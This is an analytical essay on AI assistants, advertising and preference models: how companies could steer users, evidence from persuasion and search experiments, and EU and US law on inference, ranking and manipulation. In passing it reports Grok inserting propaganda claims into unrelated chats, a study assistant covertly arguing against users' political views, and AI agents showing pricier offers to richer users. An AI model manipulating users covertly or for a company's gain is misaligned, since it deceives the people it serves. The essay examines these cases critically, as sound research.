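OpenAI has also promised that adverts don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that it does not "optimize for time spent". The second promise is less reassuring than it sounds, because a company can earn a lot from clicks and purchases without keeping anyone online for longer. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that in most campaigns advertisers now pay by the click or aim for outcomes such as purchases.

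Some of the early terms have also changed. In February, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said that if several advertisers matched a conversation, ChatGPT would first show the one most relevant to it. The current help page lists advertisers' bids as a factor alongside relevance. This is normal in online advertising, but it lets a company pay to move ahead of a more relevant rival. In August, OpenAI added that it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. In advertising, "native" usually describes adverts that resemble the content around them, and these would be hard to keep clearly separate from answers.

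Running adverts and answers on separate systems removes the most direct way for an advertiser to influence an answer, but OpenAI still has an incentive to train ChatGPT in ways that lead to more shopping conversations. OpenAI says it optimises answers for helpfulness, and there is no evidence that it does otherwise. Outside researchers could test this by asking ChatGPT the same questions from free accounts with adverts and paid accounts without them, then comparing how many purchases it recommends to each. The test would miss any change OpenAI made for all users.

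Google has a stronger financial reason to sell adverts in AI conversations, because those conversations may replace searches that already make money. *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) reported in October that growth in Google's search revenue had slowed for a second consecutive quarter, which the company attributed partly to lower earnings from AI Mode, its conversational search. A day later, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reported that Google was extending adverts in AI Mode to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions. By December, Google was preparing adverts for its Gemini assistant and planned to use conversations to identify commercial intent, according to *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026). Meta already uses conversations to target adverts.

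### A market in people's intentions

In 2024 Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of the University of Cambridge warned of an "intention economy", in which companies infer people's plans from their conversations with AI and sell access to those plans, or the chance to influence them. Companies already do much of this inference. OpenAI tells advertisers that its software considers the "intent" of a conversation. eMarketer's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks* reported an OpenAI executive's statement that 20% of weekly users show "commercial intent", which is over 200 million of more than a billion people. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that advertisers were using Magnite's and PubMatic's software to set budgets and bid for space in ChatGPT.

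But an advertiser pays OpenAI for a chance to reach someone whose conversation seems relevant, not for the intentions themselves, and never learns what that person wrote. *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026) reports that advertisers also can't see the queries that OpenAI's software writes to match their adverts. This protects Alice's privacy, but it also means that only OpenAI holds the information and advertisers have to trust its account of what she wanted.

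Selling access to people who are about to buy something is also an old business, and search engines have done it for more than twenty years. Someone who types "cheap mattress" shows quite clearly what they want to buy. A conversation reveals more, because Alice may explain that her back hurts, that she can spend €300 and that she has to decide before her sister visits, perhaps before she has decided to buy anything.

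The more important difference is that an assistant can help form the intention. OpenAI tells marketers that ChatGPT can help people frame a decision, choose their criteria and move closer to acting. A search engine can influence these things through the pages it ranks first, but an assistant does it in a conversation, often with someone who has asked for advice. If the company also sells access to people who are about to buy, it gains when more conversations end with someone wanting to buy something.

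This evidence does not show that companies already sell influence over people's plans. All adverts are meant to influence what people buy, and a labelled advert under an answer is a familiar kind. An assistant that changed its advice for a fee would be much better evidence of an intention economy. For example, it might tell Alice to look for a firm mattress because a maker of firm mattresses had paid for that advice.

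## How control of preference models becomes power over people

An assistant that recommended firm mattresses for a fee would have power over Alice only if she tended to follow its advice. A company may have every reason to influence people and still be bad at it. The argument that companies with preference models really do have power over people has four steps:

1. The company predicts how people will respond to what it shows them or does for them.
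2. It controls what they see, or what an assistant does on their behalf.
3. It serves very many people.
4. Those people find it hard to leave.

If all these conditions hold, a few employees can change what millions of people do, and anyone who dislikes the change can do little about it. A company that meets only some of the conditions has much less power. For example, a video app controls what its users see, but it can't change their behavior much if they can switch to an equally good rival in a minute.

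Nobody disputes the scale, since one change to ChatGPT's instructions can reach more than a billion people. The other steps need more evidence.

### Performative power

*Performative power* is how far a firm can change people's behaviour, on average, by changing its algorithm. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define it as

P = max over f of (1/n) · Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

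Here n is the number of people, z(u) is what person u does under the current algorithm, and z_f(u) is what they would do if the firm switched to algorithm f. The function dist measures how far apart the two are, and E averages over chance. The firm's power is the largest average change in people's behavior that it could cause by switching to any available algorithm.

Suppose a platform has three users and could replace its ranking with one that shows more game clips or one that shows fewer. The table gives the minutes of game clips that each person would watch in an evening:

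| Ranking | Alice | Ben | Chloe | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 40 | 10 | 0 | |
| More game clips | 55 | 30 | 5 | 13.3 |
| Fewer game clips | 10 | 5 | 0 | 11.7 |

The platform's performative power over this behaviour is 13.3 minutes. If it can choose a separate ranking for each person, it can move Alice by 30 minutes, Ben by 20 and Chloe by 5, which raises the average to 18.3 minutes. Hardt and colleagues similarly prove that, in their model, a monopolist has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each individual.

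The measure counts every change in behaviour, including changes that people want. It also describes what a firm could do, which may be very different from what it does. It is practical for regulators because they don't have to decide which market a firm competes in, which is difficult when a service is free to users and funded by advertisers.

Hardt and colleagues use the measure to distinguish learning from steering. A firm that can't change people's behaviour can only learn, which means fitting its model to the way they already behave. If it can also steer them, it may do better by making them more predictable or more profitable. Steering can reduce the firm's losses by at most 4·L·P more than learning does, where L is how sharply those losses respond to changes in behaviour. If L is 1 and P is 0.01, the extra reduction is at most 0.04, so the firm has little reason to steer.

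In the model, a firm's power also depends on whether people can leave. A video creator who would gain €100 from a platform's recommendation but could earn €70 elsewhere will spend at most €30 on remaking her videos to suit the platform's algorithm. If she could earn €100 elsewhere, she would not change them at all. In a simplified version with two firms that offer perfect substitutes, neither has any power. But real services are rarely such close substitutes, and firms that act together regain the power of a monopoly.

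### An experiment on search results

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured a search engine's performative power over what people click. The researchers recruited 85 people to install a browser extension and search as usual for up to five months. For each search, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped some of the results or hid adverts and shopping boxes. It did this in about 40 milliseconds, before the page appeared. The researchers analysed 45,625 clicks, nearly all on Google.

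The top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place but only 24% when it swapped places with the second. When it swapped with the third, its share fell by 27 percentage points. Google's performative power over clicks on the top result was therefore at least 27 percentage points in this group. For searches where Google normally shows a shopping box, the researchers estimated that moving the top result down one place and putting adverts and boxes above it together reduced its clicks by 66%.

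In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison services in search results while displaying its own in prominent boxes. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. A rival that loses two-thirds of its visitors this way may not survive, even if every user finds something acceptable to buy.

The extension had no information about the people whose results it rearranged. Control over the page was enough to redirect them, so prediction, the first step of the argument, matters less than it seems to. The experiment also shows how a company's data can mislead it about what people want, since whichever result came first got the most clicks. But Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than the others did when the extension moved them there, which suggests that Google had ranked them sensibly.

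The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted by email, so the exact percentages may not apply to everyone. The changes were also small enough that people didn't notice them. An earlier experiment on Bing, which was part of the Commission's case, ended after a week because it made the results too poor. A search engine can probably redirect people between decent results for years, but it would lose them if it kept sending them to bad ones.

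### What personal data add to persuasion

The best-known early evidence comes from advertising experiments that Sandra Matz and co-authors reported in 2017, which reached more than 3.5 million Facebook users. They showed people adverts that either matched or did not match the personality their likes suggested. In the experiment for a beauty retailer, people who saw a matching advert were about 50% more likely to buy something. But there were only 390 purchases among about 3.1 million people, so the increase amounted to a few sales per hundred thousand people. Dean Eckles and co-authors objected that Facebook's software had chosen which members of each audience saw each advert, so the groups may have differed from the start.

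Language models can write a different message for each person at almost no cost. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz et al., 2024) found that messages tailored by ChatGPT could influence people's attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health.

A debate experiment left it unclear how much, if at all, personal data makes GPT-4 more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a human or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. The odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher with GPT-4 when it had these facts than with a human who lacked them. Humans did no better with the facts than without. The paper originally reported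 that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the facts than without them, but Salvi and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (2026) because of a calculation error. The estimated advantage from personal data is still 49%, but plausible values range from −3% to +128%.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about political issues. Personalisation made the models slightly more persuasive, moving opinions by an extra 0.43 points out of 100, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

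Smaller experiments have had mixed results. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, gave people ten cents to divide between themselves and six cancer charities after reading appeals. Tailoring the appeals to the reader increased donations in one experiment but not in the other, where appeals written for a different sort of person from the reader did worse. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) found no significant effect on parents' climate views or donations, whether or not the letters were personal.

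Researchers disagree partly because they choose different comparisons. Suppose a suitable appeal raises 5.1 cents, a good general one 5.0 and an unsuitable one 4.5. Tailoring adds 0.6 cents compared with the unsuitable appeal, but only 0.1 compared with the general one. The beauty experiment made the first comparison, and Hackenburg and colleagues made the second. Strong general messages are also easier to produce now. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written adverts with human ones. People liked them about equally when both suited the reader's personality, but preferred the AI's adverts 59% of the time when both used general appeals, such as citing an authority.

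Researchers also measure different outcomes. People may call a message persuasive without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language or personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change how much they gave to charity.

Conversation may also make a profile less necessary. If Alice tells a chatbot that she opposes a tax because her brother runs a small shop, the chatbot can answer that objection without knowing her age or personality. This would help explain why long conversations persuade people without personal data. None of these experiments used the years of messages, purchases and clicks that a large company may hold, so richer data could still have a larger benefit.

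### Covert persuasion in ordinary use

The people in these experiments had agreed to talk about the subject, whereas a company that wanted to influence its users would usually have to wait for the subject to come up. But in May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, including ones about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed at once. Peter (2025), in *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power*, describes reports from that July that Grok had consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering some controversial questions. Peter takes such episodes as evidence of how a company could use a chatbot for propaganda, but also of how poorly companies control what their chatbots produce.

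Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler approach. They built an assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some voters had an assistant that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the topic fitted naturally. Others had an ordinary assistant, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

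Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point with covert persuasion, which could easily be chance, and by about 21 points with the open conversation.

The covert assistant had few opportunities to persuade, because it mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations. 40% of its users never saw the topic, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to encourage it. When the assistant raised the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who saw more mentions were no more persuaded than people who saw fewer, which suggests that brief asides do little even when repeated.

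Users of the covert assistant were also more likely to think it was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that large-scale covert political persuasion would be hard to do well without detection.

The researchers who tested the covert assistant kept it restrained and changed only its instructions, whereas a company could also train a model to persuade. Feeds can shift opinions more easily than an assistant can, because they can show political posts before a user asks anything. In an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, X's algorithm moved opinions further than the covert assistant had, although the two experiments measured different opinions.

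Assistants have far more chances to persuade people about shopping than about politics, because people rarely ask a chatbot how to vote but constantly ask what to buy. The assistant can then spend the whole conversation on its recommendation. The results for open persuasion may be a better guide to what a company could do in shopping, though Alice can also check a recommended mattress against other people's reviews.

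### Prices and offers

A preference model can also help a company decide what to charge each customer. Suppose a mattress costs a shop €100, and Alice would pay up to €300 for it and Ben up to €240. If the shop must charge both the same price, it earns the most at €240, for a profit of €280. If it knows what each would pay, it can charge Alice €300 and Ben €240, which raises its profit to €340, and the extra €60 comes from Alice. But if Ben would pay only €180, the most profitable single price is €300, and he doesn't buy one. A personal price would then let him buy a mattress, while Alice would still pay €300.

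Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested personal prices at ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website whose customers were employers. In results they published in 2023, they estimated that personal prices would raise profits by 19% over the best single price. More than 60% of customers would benefit, but customers as a group would lose.

There is still little official evidence on how common this is. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published initial findings on companies that sell pricing tools to shops. These companies had at least 250 clients, including grocers and clothes shops, and their tools could use a person's location, browsing history, mouse movements and abandoned shopping baskets. The staff gave hypothetical examples to protect confidential documents, and two of the five commissioners objected that publication was premature. The findings show that shops can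 buy such tools, but not how often they charge people different prices or how large the differences are.

In one of the hypothetical examples, a new parent sees more expensive baby thermometers at the top of the search results. Only the order of the products changes, not their prices. A 2018 European Commission study found that about three in five of the shopping websites it tested personalised the ranking of offers, but found no consistent evidence of personal prices. This makes sense for shops, since customers can spot a personal price by comparing receipts but rarely know what someone else saw first. The AI agents that recommended more expensive flights to rich users also changed which offers they showed, not the prices.

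### Why people stay

A company with more users may build a better model, which attracts more users and improves the model again. But the advantage shrinks as the company grows. The random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of people, so going from 10,000 users to a million removes 90% of it. Going from 100 million to 200 million removes only 29% of the small error that remains. Size matters more for unusual tastes. If one person in a million shares Alice's interest in radio telescopes, a platform with a billion users can learn from about 1,000 of them, while one with ten million users can learn from about ten.

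Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker looked for such an advantage in 2017, after regulators had pressed search engines to keep people's searches for less time. They found little evidence that search results became less accurate. But they tested the effect of losing old data, and a small rival may lack recent data as well.

People may stay with a product more out of habit than for its quality. *Google's Chrome Antitrust Paradox* (2024) notes that Google's search engine has been the default in Chrome from the start. In an experiment with American desktop users, reported by Hunt Allcott and co-authors in 2025, asking Google users to choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. But when the researchers paid people to use Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep it. Many people apparently stayed with Google because they had never given Bing a proper try, and asking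 them to choose did little to change that.

An AI assistant that remembers Alice's projects, allergies and quarrels should be harder to leave than a search engine. There is little direct evidence on this yet, and some of it suggests otherwise. Velez and colleagues asked people joining their platform to have their existing assistant summarize what it knew about them, so that the new assistant could start from that summary. Participants' trust in the new assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale within four weeks. A written memory may therefore be fairly easy to move, if companies allow it. A feed is probably harder to leave, because a rival can't use its embedding of Alice and her friends won't move just because she does.

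Using one assistant for everything could matter more than memory. Suppose an assistant is worth €3 a month more to Alice than its best rival in each of five areas: shopping, email, travel, health and work. If she had to use the same assistant for all five, the company could make its shopping advice €15 a month worse before she would gain by leaving. If she could choose a separate assistant for shopping, the limit would be €3. This follows Hardt and colleagues' reasoning that a firm's power depends on how much better it is than the alternative. It is uncertain whether people will rely on one assistant for so much, but companies already combine services. Meta, for example, uses assistant conversations to choose posts and adverts.

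### Zuboff, Chollet and their critics

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), the best-known account of this power, Shoshana Zuboff argues that companies collect far more data about people than they need to improve their services. They turn this "behavioural surplus" into predictions, which they sell to other businesses. Competition for better predictions then leads companies to shape behaviour, because they can predict it most accurately when they help to cause it. One of her examples is the phone game Pokémon Go, where businesses paid to have players drawn to their premises.

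Hardt and colleagues' distinction between learning and steering captures part of this argument, but on their account a company gains from making people more predictable only if it has enough power to change them. Zuboff tends to assume that it has this power.

In *What worries me about AI* (2018), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, pointed out that a social network both observes people and chooses what they see. Its software can therefore learn to influence them by trying something, watching the response and adjusting, much as it learns to play a game. It could move Alice away from an opinion by showing what she posts about it only to people who will attack her, or encourage the opinion by choosing people who will agree. Chollet proposed letting users set the goals that the algorithms pursue.

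Chollet thought a product was dangerous if it met most of four conditions: it observes people and chooses what they see, it is central to their lives, it has a social element, and its owner profits from manipulating them. He believed Facebook met them and search engines did not, partly because people could easily switch between search engines. Nautilus' *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google?* (2018) reported a Twitter argument over this exemption, in which the journalist Glenn Greenwald replied that Google also used AI with little public oversight. The later experiments support Greenwald, because search engines can redirect a large share of clicks and people switch less readily than Chollet assumed. Today's AI assistants also come closer to his conditions than search did in 2018, because people tell them their thoughts and some assistants carry adverts.

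Chollet said that Facebook was in effect in control of people's political beliefs. The Verge's *If Facebook controls your mind* replied that he underestimated how hard it is to change people's minds. The evidence since then mostly supports that reply. In 2020, showing people different feeds for three months produced no measurable change in their attitudes.

Cory Doctorow's *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) takes the objection further. When a fringe idea spreads, Doctorow thinks it is more likely that something else has made people readier to believe it than that its supporters have become more persuasive. He thinks critics who credit companies with mind control are repeating the companies' own sales pitch to advertisers. In his view, the real problem is monopoly, which lets a company decide what people find and makes it hard for them to go elsewhere.

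Advertising can look much more effective than it is. When eBay stopped paying for adverts on searches for its own name, 99.5% of the visitors still came through the ordinary results. Targeting the people most likely to buy makes a company more likely to overestimate an advert's effect. Suppose a company shows an advert to the 1,000 people it predicts are most likely to buy a telescope, and 100 of them do. If 98 would have bought one anyway, the advert led to only two purchases, even though the company counts all 100 in its sales report.

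The critics are therefore right that knowing what someone will do is different from being able to change it. Their case is weaker when people have no strong opinion and take what comes first. A company that can't persuade Alice to change her vote may still decide which shop she buys from and which local news she reads. This depends much more on controlling the page and having a large share of the users than on understanding her personality.

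### Influence over satisfied users

Suppose Alice loves her feed, but the company that runs it quietly moves a local candidate's posts down because the candidate wants to tax the company. Alice doesn't miss posts she never knew about, so she still gives the feed top marks in every survey. Similarly, users of the covert assistant in the experiment by Velez and colleagues trusted it about as much as other people trusted an ordinary assistant, and used it about as often.

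The company has wronged Alice by concealing that it demotes its opponents, which she would probably object to. If she knew, she could look for the candidate's posts elsewhere or discount what she saw. Her satisfaction counts for little if it depends on her not knowing, and for even less if the company has spent years shaping what satisfies her.

The practice also affects people other than Alice. The candidate loses votes, and people who have never used the feed may get a mayor they would not otherwise have had. Even if Alice read about the practice and accepted it, she could not consent for them. Similarly, people who use a search engine cannot consent for a shop that loses its visitors when the search results change.

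The company may also have too much power even if it never demotes anyone. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person with a kind master is still unfree, because the master can interfere whenever he likes. On this view, Alice is unfree if nothing stops the company from using its ranking against her, even if it has behaved well so far.

Applied strictly, this standard would condemn almost everyone whom others rely on, including the only baker in a village. It seems reasonable to expect stronger limits on a company as it reaches more people and as outsiders find it harder to see what it does. The baker can overcharge his neighbours but can't affect a national election. Newspaper owners have always been able to favour candidates, but all their readers get the same front page, so opponents can buy a copy and complain, whereas nobody but Alice sees her feed. If independent researchers could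 regularly compare what the feed shows to people like Alice, the company would find it much harder to bury the candidate's posts, even if its ranking code stayed the same.

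## What the law allows companies to infer and act on

No general rule in the EU or the United States forbids a company from learning what Alice wants and filling her feed accordingly. In the EU, data protection law governs what the company collects and infers, while newer laws on platforms, AI and consumer rights govern what it does with the result. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so Alice's rights there depend largely on which state she lives in.

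### Inferences as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice applied this to an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam script. It held that opinions and assessments count as personal data if they relate to someone through their content, purpose or effect. A company's estimate that Alice likes game clips is therefore almost certainly her personal data, even if it is wrong, and she can ask to see it.

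Stricter rules apply to data that reveal someone's health, political opinions or sexual orientation, among other things. Companies may not process such data without explicit consent or another narrow exception. Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his private interests. An ethics commission published such declarations online. The court ruled that the stricter rules covered a partner's name, because readers could deduce a person's sexual orientation from it. Taken literally, the ruling covers much of the data companies hold, since likes, purchases and viewing histories support similar deductions.

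The court went further in a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority (C-252/21). It held that the stricter rules apply whether or not the sensitive information is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it. The rules therefore also protect a man whom a model wrongly labels as gay.

The German authority had ordered Meta in 2019 to stop combining Facebook data with data from its other services and from outside websites unless users consented. Meta argued that it needed the data to provide a personalised service. The judges accepted that personalised content is useful to users but doubted that a social network needs it, since Meta could offer an equivalent service without it. They also held that Meta's interest in funding itself through personalised adverts did not justify processing the data without consent. Users must be able to refuse and still use the service,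 although Meta may, if necessary, charge an appropriate fee for a version without this processing.

Meta then offered EU users a choice between consenting and paying. In April 2025 the European Commission fined it €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, which applies to the largest "gatekeeper" platforms, because neither choice was an equivalent service that used less personal data. Meta agreed to offer less personalised adverts from January 2026. That option came almost seven years after the German order, and Meta can still build a detailed model of anyone who consents.

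### A right to reasonable inferences

Being able to see an inference is of limited use if the company never has to justify it. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that data protection law controls what goes into a model much more closely than what comes out. They proposed a new right for "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain:

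1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision;
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could then challenge the inference. Suppose a lender infers from Alice's midnight viewing that she is impulsive and refuses her a loan. The lender might pass the third test, if people who watch clips at midnight do repay less often, and still fail the first, because many people would object to being judged on what they watch in private.

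Two later rulings moved partly towards this proposal. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. In 2025 it held that people can demand an explanation of how a company used their data in such a decision. Neither ruling requires the inference to be reasonable. Although thousands of clips take up Alice's evenings, the proposal would probably not cover her feed, because no single clip is an important decision.

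### What protection friends and non-users have

The GDPR protects anyone whose data a company processes, whether or not they have an account. If Ben uploads an address book that includes Alice's phone number, the number is still her data, and the company must normally tell her that it has it unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. In 2021, Ireland's data protection authority fined WhatsApp €225 million, partly for not properly informing non-users about what it did with their phone numbers.

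Alice has much less control over what Ben reveals about himself. If the company predicts from his viewing that she would like astronomy, the prediction is her personal data but his viewing history is not. She can object to the prediction, but she can't make the company delete the pattern that produced it. She can also object only if she knows that a company she has never dealt with has made a prediction about her. Data protection law therefore deals with individual predictions better than with data externalities.

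California's law has a similar gap. It counts inferences used to profile someone's preferences as personal information, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that companies must disclose these inferences on request, even those they produced internally. But the right to delete covers only information a company collected from the person asking, so it would not cover an entry about them in Ben's address book.

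### The proposed changes to EU data law

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital rules. The Council gave final approval to the part on AI in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The part on data protection is still under negotiation.

The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that information would not necessarily count as personal just because it could be used to identify someone. An embedding of Alice stored under a random number might then have fallen outside the law for some of the companies holding it. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states rejected the narrower definition in the position they agreed in October 2026.

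They did accept a new rule on using personal data for AI. The Austrian campaign group noyb argues in *AI* that this rule would automatically treat a company's "legitimate interest" as overriding people's rights whenever it trains or uses AI, including the rights of people who were never its customers. If noyb is right, companies could try to avoid the 2023 Meta ruling by describing their preference models as AI, which they usually are. But noyb opposes the change, and its claim that companies could do "basically anything" is probably too strong. The group notes that the text refers to people's existing right to object, and White's report mentions a need for appropriate safeguards.

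Parliament still had no position in late October. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, attributes a pause in Parliament's talks to divisions within its largest political group.

### Rules on ranking

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, other than small ones, to state in their terms of service the main criteria their recommenders use and why some matter more than others. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that does not use profiling. They don't have to make that feed the default or publish the exact weights their recommenders use, though X does publish its weights.

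How a platform presents the option of a feed without profiling can matter as much as whether it offers one. Facebook and Instagram switched users who had chosen that option back to the profiled feed when they closed the app or moved to another section. In October 2025 a Dutch court ruled for the campaign group Bits of Freedom and ordered Meta to keep the user's choice. Meta said it would appeal.

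The largest platforms must also assess every year whether their services create "systemic risks" to elections, public debate or people's well-being, and reduce any they find. Independent auditors check their compliance, and approved researchers can ask for data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's autoplay, endless scrolling and highly personalised recommendations broke the Act because of their addictive design.

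### The ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban covers a system only if all of the following are true:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
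- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It, too, applies only when the system materially distorts behaviour and causes significant harm.

Alice's feed would probably pass both tests. It openly shows her game clips, and an evening of them does her little harm. A chatbot that persuaded a man in debt to take out a ruinous loan would be a much clearer violation. Since the first ban covers effects as well as aims, a company could not defend itself just by showing that nobody had intended the result. But a law that requires significant harm to someone is hard to apply to small losses spread over millions of people.

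### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on it, and the rules would apply a year after the final version came into force. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) gives one timetable in which the Act would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

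The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act makes clear that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). Consumer law could then apply to a feed that keeps Alice scrolling even if she never buys anything. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the Commission's KIDS Act, proposed in September, are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

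For adults, the main remedy for addictive design would be to require companies to let people turn off features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and engagement streaks. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default but decided against it, partly out of concern for business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, compares the result to cookie banners, which leave people to protect themselves one click at a time. The comparison seems fair, since few people change their Facebook settings. She adds that 58% of the consultation's respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted these features to be opt-in. However, people who answer such consultations are rarely typical users.

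The rules on profiling are narrower. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that the Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised adverts that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposal does not include one. It would ban profiled adverts only if they use sensitive data or the company is reasonably certain that the person is a minor. It would ban personalised prices only if they are likely to cause harm and the trader is reasonably certain that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. For most adults, the main protection would remain the EU rule that sellers must disclose when an automated system has personalised a price.

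The proposal goes furthest on AI agents that buy things. The first time Alice used one, she would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some (such as those above a maximum price) or none. If the agent's provider was paid for proposing a purchase, or had another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get her confirmation, even if she had told it to buy without asking. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes this as a duty of loyalty written as a product specification.

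An agent earning commission on an €800 mattress would therefore have to ask Alice first. An agent that earned no commission but wrongly assumed she wanted an expensive mattress could buy one without asking, unless she had set a price limit. Price limits worked well with most of the capable models that Priyanshu and colleagues tested, so the confirmation settings could correct some errors as well as conflicts of interest.

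### Prices and assistants in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. This test is hard to apply to personalized prices because customers who are charged more can often shop elsewhere, and other customers pay less.

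New York requires disclosure instead. Since November 2025, most businesses that use a customer's personal data to set a price by algorithm have had to say so next to the price. A federal judge rejected a free speech challenge from retailers shortly before the law took effect. Customers can't learn from the notice whether they are paying more or less than other people. A shop that charges everyone the same but shows Alice the expensive mattresses first doesn't need to post a notice.

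State laws on assistants mostly address safety. California, for example, requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Utah has gone further, and since 2025 has barred mental health chatbots from choosing or tailoring adverts for other products based on what people tell them. OpenAI has similarly decided not to show adverts in conversations about mental health, but it could reverse that decision.

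In August 2026 a federal appeals court made it easier for people to use agents that platforms don't control. Amazon had obtained an order against Perplexity's shopping agent under a computer misuse law. According to Legal 500, the court lifted the order and held, on the evidence before it, that the user who directed the agent was the one accessing Amazon's systems.

American lawmakers have less freedom to regulate feeds, because the Constitution protects editorial choices. In 2024 the Supreme Court indicated that a platform is exercising free speech when it selects posts according to its own content standards. It did not decide whether this applies to an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour. A feed that gives Alice more of what she clicks on may therefore be easier to regulate than one that reflects its owner's opinions, even though the second gives the owner more direct influence.

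### Which rules address influence and error

Few of these rules would limit a company's influence over Alice if its model of her were accurate, she had consented to it, and she were happy with her feed. They also do little when a company predicts her clicks perfectly but wrongly assumes that she values what she clicks on.

| Rule | Accurate model with great influence | Systematic error about what people value |
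|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Little effect once people consent | People can correct facts, but rarely the assumption behind an inference |
| Digital Services Act | Covers risks to elections and public debate on the largest platforms | Covers errors that harm well-being on a large scale |
| AI Act's ban on manipulation | Only with manipulation and significant harm | Only with manipulation and significant harm |
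| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Exposes some conflicts of interest | Lets people turn off some features and limit an agent's purchases |
| New York's pricing law | Reveals that a price is personal | No effect |
| Competition law | Can stop a dominant firm from favouring its own services | No effect |

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, but a company can still misuse accurate data. The prediction "Alice will probably watch this game clip" can be accurate, and the company's mistake is to treat it as a reason to show her the clip. The company doesn't have to record that step in a form she could correct.

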